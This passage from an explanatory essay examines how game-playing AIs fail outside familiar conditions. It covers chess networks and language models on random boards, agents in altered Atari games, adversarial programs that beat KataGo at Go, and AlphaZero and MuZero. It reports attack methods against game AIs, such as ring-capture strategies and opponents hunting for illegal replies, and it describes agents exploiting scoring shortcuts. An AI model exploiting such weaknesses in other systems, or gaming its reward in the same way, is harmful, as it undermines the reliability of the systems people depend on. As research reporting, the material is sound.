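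Balogh and Jelasity then tested the networks against automated opponents. The opponents always moved legally, and they succeeded if the network made an illegal move at any point in the game. One network had been trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in about 11% of games when the first few moves came from the network's training data, and in nearly 50% when each side began with 30 random moves. Another opponent chose whichever move made an illegal reply most likely. The same change in openings raised its success rate from under 40% to 86%.

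Balogh and Jelasity think that a chess network trained on good games looks more reliable than it is. It learns to put nearly all its weight on a few strong moves, which lead the game back towards familiar positions, where it rarely makes mistakes. Random opening moves remove this protection by putting the network in unfamiliar positions.

Many of their networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. A bishop moves the same way on move 151 as on move 20, so what these networks had learned depended partly on the length of the game.

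These networks followed the rules much less reliably than the one that received the whole board. Keeping track of the pieces may be a large part of the difficulty, but these networks were also smaller and learned from different data, so the comparison can't establish this conclusively.

### Language models on random boards

General-purpose language models have read a great deal about chess along with everything else. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked how much of their skill survives when the position looks like nothing in a chess book. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they built three sets of 500 positions that they expected to be more or less well covered by it:

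- *Familiar positions* had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- *Nearly familiar positions* came from ten random legal moves by each side. None of them was in the database, but they still looked roughly like the early part of a game.
- *Random positions* had the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Many of them could never arise in a real game.

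The researchers scored each move by its *centipawn loss*, which is how much the move worsened the player's position in Stockfish's evaluation, measured in hundredths of a pawn. If a player who is half a pawn ahead makes a move that leaves them two and a half pawns behind, the loss is 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. A move that loses under 10 centipawns is practically as good as the best move, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that score.

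The comparison engine was Leela Chess Zero, which is open source, learned by playing against itself, and combines a neural network with search. It had two seconds per position. Each cell of the table gives the average centipawn loss, followed by the share of illegal moves.

| Player | Familiar | Nearly familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 3.9; 0% | 17.7; 0% | 53.7; 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14.0; 0.2% | 207.2; 8.2% | 728.6; 51.6% |
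| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal reasoning | 34.8; 2.2% | 434.1; 17.0% | 829.7; 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.5; 3.0% | 440.8; 21.0% | 838.0; 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3; 0% | 69.5; 0% | 286.8; 12.4% |

Leela's middle figure is calculated from its average of 25.1 over all three sets. The GPT-5 rows use the moves that GPT-5 gave as a starting square and a target square. When it used ordinary chess notation, GPT-5 made rather more illegal moves at minimal reasoning effort.

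With little reasoning, all three language models made respectable opening moves but played badly on the random boards. GPT-5 made some illegal moves there, and its legal ones were no better than legal moves chosen at random.

Claude's illegal-move rate of 72% on the 500 random positions counts 200 replies that reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). Claude reached the limit because it reasoned in prose despite being told to give only an answer. Without those replies, its rate was 54%. Those 200 positions may have been harder than the rest, so its rate without a limit is uncertain.

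Leela made no illegal moves, but this doesn't show that its network learned the rules better than GPT-5 did. Chess engines normally choose from a list of legal moves that ordinary code generates, so Leela could hardly have made an illegal one. Centipawn loss is a fairer comparison. Leela's loss rose from almost nothing to about half a pawn. This is a real decline, but Leela still played far better than any of the language models.

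In one of the random positions, White is in check and has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. Stockfish and Leela both moved the king to a safe square, after which Black could not stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried a knight move, but both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 got out of check by capturing with the knight, which was legal but gave up the win. The random player used as a baseline chose the same capture.

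### What more reasoning changed

The two GPT-5 rows are the most informative in the table because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the nearly familiar boards. On the random boards, it made far fewer illegal moves than it did with less reasoning, and its average loss fell by almost two thirds.

Pleiss and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5 still played much worse on random boards than on familiar ones. With minimal reasoning, it lost about 16 times as much per move on random boards, and with moderate reasoning about 25 times as much. Each 1,000 tokens of reasoning cut the loss by 23% on familiar boards but by only 4% on random ones. They conclude that reasoning, as current models do it, mainly amplifies memory.

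The ratio is a poor measure of robustness. It rose because its denominator, GPT-5's loss on familiar boards, dropped almost to zero. The gap between GPT-5's losses on random and familiar boards shrank from nearly 800 centipawns to under 300. Leela's ratio of about 14 would make it barely more robust than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, even though Leela lost half a pawn per move on random boards and GPT-5 lost more than eight.

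GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one, and still played much worse on the random one. So reasoning can partly make up for unfamiliarity, but in this case it did so slowly. This is closer to what one would expect from a person playing an unfamiliar position with limited time than to pure recall.

### Are strange positions simply harder?

A player might do worse on random boards because they are unfamiliar or because they are more difficult. They have undefended pieces and exposed kings, so one wrong move can lose the game. Leela's decline suggests that difficulty explains some of the drop in performance, although random boards are unfamiliar to Leela too. Nobody has tested people on these positions. Strong players would presumably do worse on them as well, since even their memory for a board is worse when the pieces are placed at random.

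Pleiss and colleagues accept that this weakens their results on move quality, and rely instead on the illegal moves. They argue that the rules are the same in every position and that checking a move against them takes a fixed procedure and no judgement, so someone who knows the rules may need longer on a strange board but should not break them more often. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts looked for double checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The letters slowed the participants down, but participants still made errors less than 1% of the time.

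The argument is good, but the three sets of positions differ in how often they test each rule. The player to move was in check in 0.4% of the familiar positions, 3.4% of the nearly familiar ones and 54% of the random ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most moves that would otherwise be legal become illegal.

A model that followed the movement rules for each piece but failed to account for check could make illegal moves in up to 0.4%, 3.4% and 54% of positions in the three sets, even if its chess ability were the same on all three. Gemini's actual rates were 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%. These figures don't prove that Gemini fails to account for check, and 8.2% is too high for that to be its only problem. But a steep rise in illegal moves can come from a single gap in how a model applies the rules, which familiar openings rarely expose.

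Positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. When the researchers excluded those positions, every model still made more illegal moves on random boards than on nearly familiar ones, but the difference was smaller. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves was 33% on nearly familiar boards and 52% on random ones. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the rates were zero and 0.9%, the latter being about two positions out of 230.

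Unfamiliarity therefore seems to have some effect of its own on models that answer quickly. When GPT-5 reasons, unfamiliarity seems to hardly affect how well it follows the rules, except in positions with a check. A cleaner test would compare common and rare positions with the same number of checks, pieces and legal moves, and Pleiss and colleagues propose a similar one. They doubt that anyone could completely separate the effects of unfamiliarity and structure, because a chess position must have an unusual structure to be unlike those in human games.

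### Where a language model's chess comes from

Researchers can vary the training data as well as the test. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained several copies of a small language model only on chess positions and their best moves, then tested them on the same checkmate puzzles. A copy trained on other puzzles found the right move in 82% of positions. A copy trained on positions from games between versions of Stockfish found it in 2%, and only 28% of its moves were legal.

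The first copy had 13.3 million training positions and the second had only 54,681, so the second may have learned too little chess of any kind. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether learning from games transfers to puzzles.

Tang's other comparison is more persuasive. The puzzle-trained model, which has 25 million parameters and can only answer chess positions, scored 82% on puzzles. ChessGPT, which other researchers had trained on chess games, books and websites, scored 28% despite being more than 100 times larger. A high puzzle score therefore can't be evidence of a broad understanding of chess, because a model can get one by learning puzzles.

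Some language models get their chess skill from another program. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that explains its moves in words and has a rating of 2697. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen contains a board-reading network taken from the chess program Leela. When the researchers removed that network, the rating fell to 514 and the model lost all 32 of its games. Some drop was inevitable, since they had trained the model to depend on the network. Even so, the 2697 rating alone is a very misleading measure of how much chess the language model itself had learned.

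General-purpose models have improved at complete games. In Game Arena, a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, they play each other from text alone, with no tools and nobody to check their moves. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition. In Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have the top two ratings. Yet Gemini 3 Flash also made illegal moves on half of the random boards. Some of the contrast comes from that test's minimal-reasoning setting, but a rating from ordinary games would not have revealed this weakness.

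The share of legal moves on familiar boards rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 86% for GPT-4o and 97% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On random boards, it rose from 4% to 32%, and then only to 35%. The newest model in the study came out in February 2026, and later models may do better.

### Search, and where engines still go wrong

The players that held up best in these experiments search ahead. Search doesn't require the position to resemble an earlier one, because it works out the consequences of each move from the rules. It also makes a large difference in ordinary chess. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's network was rated 2292 when it picked the most promising move without searching, and 2858 when it guided a search.

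These results don't establish that search is the reason Leela plays steadily on random boards, because Leela also has the rules built in and has practised chess far more than any language model. Separating these causes would require switching off Leela's search and measuring how much more its play worsens on random boards than on familiar ones.

When an engine stops searching, it relies on learned judgement to evaluate the position, and this leaves it with weak spots. *Diversifying AI* (2023), which is about making chess programs more creative, describes several. Modern engines tend to blunder when they have very little time to search, and people have developed anti-computer tactics to exploit what engines overlook. Engines have also failed to solve some positions, including some *fortresses*, in which the weaker side has set up a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Fortresses are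 hard for engines because the stronger side is far ahead on material in every line they examine. The engine therefore reports a large advantage, even though a person can see that no progress is possible.

Steingrimsson, a researcher mentioned in the same paper, tested several versions of Leela on difficult positions of this kind and concluded that Leela struggled to generalise to them. However, lists of such positions go out of date, and engines now easily solve one of the paper's own examples, a position from 2004.

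*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for mistakes without needing a stronger player. If a player has only one legal move, for instance, making it should hardly change the estimated chance of winning. Leela passed such checks most of the time, but in some positions its estimate changed drastically after a forced move. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%.

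The researchers also altered boards in ways that should not affect the evaluation, and compared Leela's estimates before and after. They found up to nine times as many failures when they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for positions where the two estimates disagreed as when they sampled positions at random.

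## Experiments with altered video games and unusual Go play

The chess experiments did not fully show why performance fell, because the unfamiliar positions were often also harder. Video games allow a cleaner test because researchers can make a game easier, or barely change it, and see whether a program that mastered the original can still play. If its score falls sharply, extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

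### Making Atari games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran this test on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. These games are the most widely used test of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. By 2020, such programs had beaten human scores in all the standard Atari games, but researchers usually tested each program on the game it had practised.

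The source code of the games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues altered running games by changing numbers in the console's memory, such as those for a car's position or a paddle's colour. The collection of changes is called HackAtari. It began with 50 variations on 16 games in *HackAtari* (2024) and had grown to more than 224 variations on over 33 games a year later.

The main experiment used 32 variations on 17 games. Six kinds of agent had learned from the pixels on the screen, and several others received information about the objects shown. The same algorithm can learn many Atari games, but each trained agent had practised only one, in most cases for 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is more than 38 days of continuous play. The agents then played the altered games without any further training.

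For comparison, 128 people played 15 of the games and one variation of each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. The table gives average scores before and after the change for the people and for two of the six pixel agents, DQN (the oldest) and IMPALA (whose performance declined least).

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
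|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
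| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Asterix: different main character | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing. In one variation, the cars were stopped, so the player had little to do but walk. DQN never got across, while IMPALA made 35 crossings. In a second variation, the cars were also stopped but arranged differently. IMPALA made only 11 crossings there, while MDQN went from almost none in the first variation to 40 in the second. An agent's success with one small change to the game was therefore a poor predictor of its success with a very similar change.

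Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey and also gets points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents had learned to prioritize punching over the rescue. When the monkeys disappeared, the agents lost their main source of points. It seems a little unfair to call this a mistake, since training had rewarded only the score. Still, human players found the points available from fruit and from reaching the joey.

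### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-explained failure is in Pong. Two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to hit a ball past the other player. The first to 21 points wins. The agent's opponent follows a simple rule, moving its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Its paddle is therefore usually at about the same height as the ball.

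In Pong, an agent can get the ball's height from the ball itself or from the opponent's paddle, so the training doesn't determine which one it learns to use. According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work by Delfosse and others found that agents had come to rely on the paddle.

Researchers often study a network with an importance map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the network's choice of action. For Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agent was following the ball, as a person would.

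To separate the two cues, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving towards the agent. Whenever the value was positive, they froze the opponent's paddle by overwriting its vertical position with the previous one. The paddle moved again only after the agent had hit the ball back. The change did not affect the ball's motion, so a player who watched the ball would not have been at a disadvantage.

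DQN had been winning by 19 points and now lost by 15. Four of the other five pixel agents lost by 13 to 18 points. The unusual look of a screen with a motionless opponent could have disrupted the agents in some other way, but hiding the opponent also lowered scores, as expected if they relied on its paddle. IMPALA still won by 6 points, so it presumably relied on the paddle much less. Two of the agents that received information about objects still won by 12.

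### The agents that held up better

Every kind of agent did worse overall on the altered games, but some declined much less than others. To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues used a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional game tester's score is 100%. IMPALA averaged above 100% even on the altered games.

That average excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results, and it is a poor guide to any particular game. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in ten of the 15 games that people also played. But its original scores were often so high that they remained high even after the drop. In the altered Space Invaders, it still scored 8,252 points, about five times the professional's score in the ordinary game.

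Nobody knows why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method was the reason. The main text of their paper also describes IMPALA as the only pixel agent with a more complex network, but an appendix lists the same style of network for PPO. PPO's scores collapsed in most games, so if the appendix is correct, the network alone can't explain IMPALA's better results.

SCoBots had the smallest drops, with scores falling by about 20% overall. These agents first turn the screen into a description of objects, then choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. Changes of colour hardly affected any of the object-based agents, because their designers had decided in advance that colour didn't matter and left it out of descriptions such as "ball, at this height". When a variation changed how a game worked, most object-based agents still lost a large part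 of their scores.

Researchers are still working on how to make agents generalise to altered games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes describing objects in relative rather than absolute terms, and uses HackAtari to test how well these descriptions generalise. *JAXtari* (2026), which rebuilds Atari-style games so that researchers can edit them directly, calls generalisation a central challenge and notes that agents with high scores can fail after small changes to a game.

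### How fair was the comparison with people?

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, 11 of them by a lot. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man.

These results compare each player with their own earlier score, which can be misleading. The formula subtracts the score of random play, about −20.6 in Pong. DQN went from 39.6 points above random to 5.6, a drop of 86%. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%. But people ended up losing by 12 points and DQN by 15, so they were about equally bad at Pong. In Space Invaders, DQN lost about nine tenths of its score but still finished well ahead of the average person.

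The order of play also favoured the people. They always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and beginners improve quickly. The study had no control group that kept playing the original game, so it could not measure how much of the gain came from practice. Before they played, at least some people also learned what had changed. The sample instructions for Freeway state that all cars are stopped, and DQN could not receive such instructions.

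The 128 people were spread over 15 games, so each average comes from about eight or nine players. The average for the altered Frostbite was 7,540, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,369 to 15,306.

A bigger problem with using these results to estimate how brittle the agents are in general is that Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. That is a reasonable way to prove that such variations exist, but it can't measure how much an agent's score would fall after a typical small change. The full set of 32 is only slightly better, because people designed those variations too. Some of the other changes did no harm. When the researchers froze the flying enemies in StarGunner, DQN's score quadrupled.

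A change of colour cut DQN's score in Breakout from 123 points to 4, which is still a striking failure even without a comparison to human players.

### What happens when people lose their cues

People also brought knowledge to the altered games that the agents had no chance to acquire. For example, anyone who has crossed a road understands at once that a chicken can cross safely when the cars have stopped. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such knowledge by making it useless.

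Researchers built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the goal. Each version had 120 players, who knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible.

| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
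| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

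In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With every cue masked, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 because so many players gave up, so the playing time of 20 minutes probably understates how hard the game was.

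Changes that departed less from players' experience slowed them down less. Turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

Dubey and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the game to a reinforcement learning agent, which needed about 4 million actions to solve it. In most versions, it made no difference whether the objects looked like anything recognizable. But the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

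This agent learned each version from scratch, whereas the HackAtari agents had to play an altered game with what they had learned from the original. Changing the pictures did not affect its performance because it had no prior knowledge of ladders and keys that the change could make useless. This does not show that it was more robust than the people.

Even without their cues, people still learned much faster than the agent. They made roughly 3,000 key inputs a minute in the small game. At that rate, 20 minutes comes to about 60,000 inputs, for a game that was too large for the agent to solve. People did keep some useful knowledge, such as which way things fall and what the arrow keys do.

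Another of their experiments looks a lot like the Pong shortcut, with people in place of the agent. A simple game contained a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The HackAtari variations counted as easy partly because they fit what people already knew, such as that stopped cars are safer than moving ones and that a red ball is still a ball. If the changes had contradicted human expectations, people would probably have done much worse, although they might still have recovered within minutes.

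### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the HackAtari experiments, people designed the changes to the games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program to look for weaknesses in Go AIs. The program could not alter the game, only place stones or pass like any other player.

They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Like the chess program Leela, KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure search in *visits*, or search steps, per move. KataGo's later networks need only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

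The attacking program, or *adversary*, played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

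A second adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, led it into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search helped KataGo, as it seemed to help in the chess experiments, but KataGo still lost most games. This is probably because the search relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

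The adversary could beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but was itself terrible at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The adversary was somewhat handicapped because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but amateurs who played it online also won.

People can use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other top Go programs in the same way.

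### How often would this matter?

Go players had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so such losses must have been rare in ordinary play.

Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary game in 10,000 produces a ring that KataGo misjudges, and that it loses all of those games. Its overall results would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point. But an opponent who knows about the rings can produce one in nearly every game. The 97% win rate measures what a determined attacker can do, and would be far too high as an estimate of how often KataGo makes this mistake against ordinary opponents. The mistake became more frequent as soon as people could read how the attack worked.

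### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. Even this small share worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games in one test. This suggests that such positions had previously been very rare in KataGo's practice. But the adversary learned to make slightly different rings and won again when Wang and colleagues trained it further against a retrained network.

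Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, investigated whether any straightforward defence would last. They tested later KataGo networks, which had practised on many more rings. They also put a program through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and the program then learned to defend. In case the design of KataGo's network was at fault, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a *vision transformer*. The table includes the result from Wang and colleagues for May 2023.

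| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same pair | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

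The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary could win only when the program searched relatively little. The program also quickly learned to beat each adversary it practised against, winning more than 95% of the time with a modest amount of search. But it didn't learn to defend against rings in general. The new rings differed in their size, their position or the stones inside them. These differences are subtle to a human player and hardly affect how to defend, and a novice who has heard about the trick can avoid every version of it.

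One adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but the recapture was illegal under a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

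KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges whether a group is safe by looking at small areas, which fails for large rings. The vision transformer's losses suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the problem is that these programs learn only by playing themselves, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They didn't test this, and they think training against a much larger variety of attacks might still work.

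The newest network in either study dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, so these win rates may no longer hold for the current program.

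## Systems that cover more domains

KataGo's developers took the core of its training method from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. Later systems cover far more domains with a single network. But a system may cover more domains just because its developers trained it on more of them, so we can't tell from the number it covers how well it will do in a new one.

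### How AlphaZero learned three games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so the program had to learn them. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero only from playing against itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017 and described in full in 2018, extended this self-play to chess and shogi. It works as follows:

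1. A neural network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). At first these outputs are meaningless, because the network starts with random numbers.
2. Before each move, the program makes 800 trips down the game tree. On each trip it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the score of every move along the path.
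3. The program plays one of the moves that the search visited most, and carries on against itself until the game ends.
4. Training then adjusts the network on positions from these games. It moves the value towards the actual result and the probabilities towards the share of visits that each move received.

On each trip, the program chooses the move with the highest total of:

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

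Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of trips through the current position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and there have been 100 trips. A pawn move has Q = 0.1, P = 0.6 and 79 trips, so its total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.175. A knight move has Q = 0, P = 0.1 and four trips, so its total is 0.1 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The program tries the knight move next, even though that move looks worse, because it has hardly been examined.

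If the knight move turns out to win, it might end up with 80% of the visits. Training then pushes the network's probability for it from 10% towards 80%, so next time the network will immediately favor a move that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Deep Blue examined about 2,500 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero. In the 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest.

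### A general method and narrow products

DeepMind used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each. The chess network could not have played shogi, because its output has 4,672 slots, one for each of 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares. The shogi network has 11,259 slots and the Go network has 362. People designed these formats and programmed the rules, which the search uses to compute the position that follows each move.

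AlphaZero's developers supplied no opening book, endgame tables or evaluation features. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating a Go board gives an equivalent position. AlphaZero gave up this advantage because pawns move in only one direction, so a rotated chess position is not equivalent. *Learning to Play* notes that AlphaZero still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, and credits it as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

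AlphaZero's method is also limited in scope. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players with opposite interests, a board that both can see, and a clear result. AlphaZero also needed about 44 million practice games for chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. DeepMind could run that many games because a computer can play chess against itself very quickly, but a machine learning to cook could not practise that fast.

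In 2020, DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess, such as one without castling. They trained a new network for each variant. This was much easier than designing a new chip for each, but the researchers still had to specify the new rules and start the training.

### Learning the rules as well

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, could plan ahead without using a program that contained the rules. It has three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. The second uses such a list and a possible action to predict the next list and any immediate reward. The third, like AlphaZero's network, estimates which actions are good and how well the game will go, but it works from a list.

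The search uses only these lists. A list doesn't have to correspond to a real board, and its numbers have no preset meaning. Training compares MuZero's predictions of rewards, results and good moves over the next few steps with what happened in the game, and adjusts all three parts together. MuZero therefore keeps information that helps with these predictions and can leave out the rest, such as a decorative background in a video game.

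MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games. AlphaZero could not have attempted the Atari games without a simulator for its search. In board games, MuZero still received a list of legal moves on each turn. It had no such list within its search, so it had to learn which moves never occur.

MuZero also learned each game with a separate network. A network trained to predict Pong would presumably have been no better prepared for chess than an untrained one. AlphaZero, too, learned each game from scratch. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the success of AlphaGo's methods at chess as a sign that the methods are general, but that success isn't evidence that playing Go makes a program better at chess.

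### Carrying knowledge from one game to another

In *Transfer Learning and Intelligence*, Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone (2008) argue that an agent that needed months of experience to master each simple task would hardly count as generally intelligent. Their example is a household assistant that has learned to buy groceries, drive children to school and collect the parents from work. If someone asks it to take laundry to the cleaner, it should learn quickly, since it already knows how to drive, follow traffic laws and plan a route.

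They tested transfer in a game called Mummy Maze. An explorer tries to reach the exit while a mummy, which takes two steps for each of the explorer's, chases him by a fixed rule. One mummy prefers to approach vertically and another horizontally. The explorer can beat either by luring it into a dead end, but a route that traps the vertical mummy can lead straight into the horizontal one, so a memorised route may not work against a different mummy.

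The program first trained on made-up mazes for which it was given the position of every wall and the mummy's behaviour. It could solve these exactly by working backwards from finished games, which takes about a million steps on an 8-by-8 grid. From the solutions it learned a rule for scoring positions. It was then run on mazes for which it was given neither the walls nor the mummy's behaviour, and it had to query what the mummy would do in each position, which was slow.

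The rule made the search significantly faster, even when the new maze had a different size, layout or exit, or a mummy that behaved differently. In some cases the program saved time even after counting the time it had spent on the practice mazes.

The transfer worked because the rule described positions from the mummy's point of view, including the walls next to it, and a dead end looks much the same from there in any maze. The researchers chose that description. AlphaZero's chess and shogi networks had no shared description of this kind, although both games involve trapping a king. Taylor and colleagues point out that people often miss an analogy between very different tasks unless told to look for one, so the researchers' contribution was not trivial.

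### One network for many tasks

A large language model covers many domains with one set of weights. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, including recipes, computer programs, court rulings and chess games. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check. Many models also learn from images.

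A user can give a language model a new task by describing it. For example, a user might invent a card game and type out the rules with two examples of play. The model's weights don't change, but the rules and examples become part of its input, and every word it produces depends on all of that input. Training on documents encourages this temporary learning. A document may define a term on its first page and use it on the tenth, and a model that picks up the definition will predict the tenth page better.

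This makes a changed goal much easier to handle. A language model asked to beat a nine-year-old only narrowly may do so badly, but unlike Deep Blue, it can try.

It is hard to tell, though, how far this ability extends beyond the training. If a model writes a good contract for the sale of a horse, it may be combining general knowledge of contracts and horses, or its training data may have contained hundreds of such contracts. There is no sharp line between these two explanations. Shogi is clearly outside the domain of AlphaZero's chess network, but a language model's adaptation domain is so large that few people outside the company that trained it can say where it ends.

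### Tests on paid work

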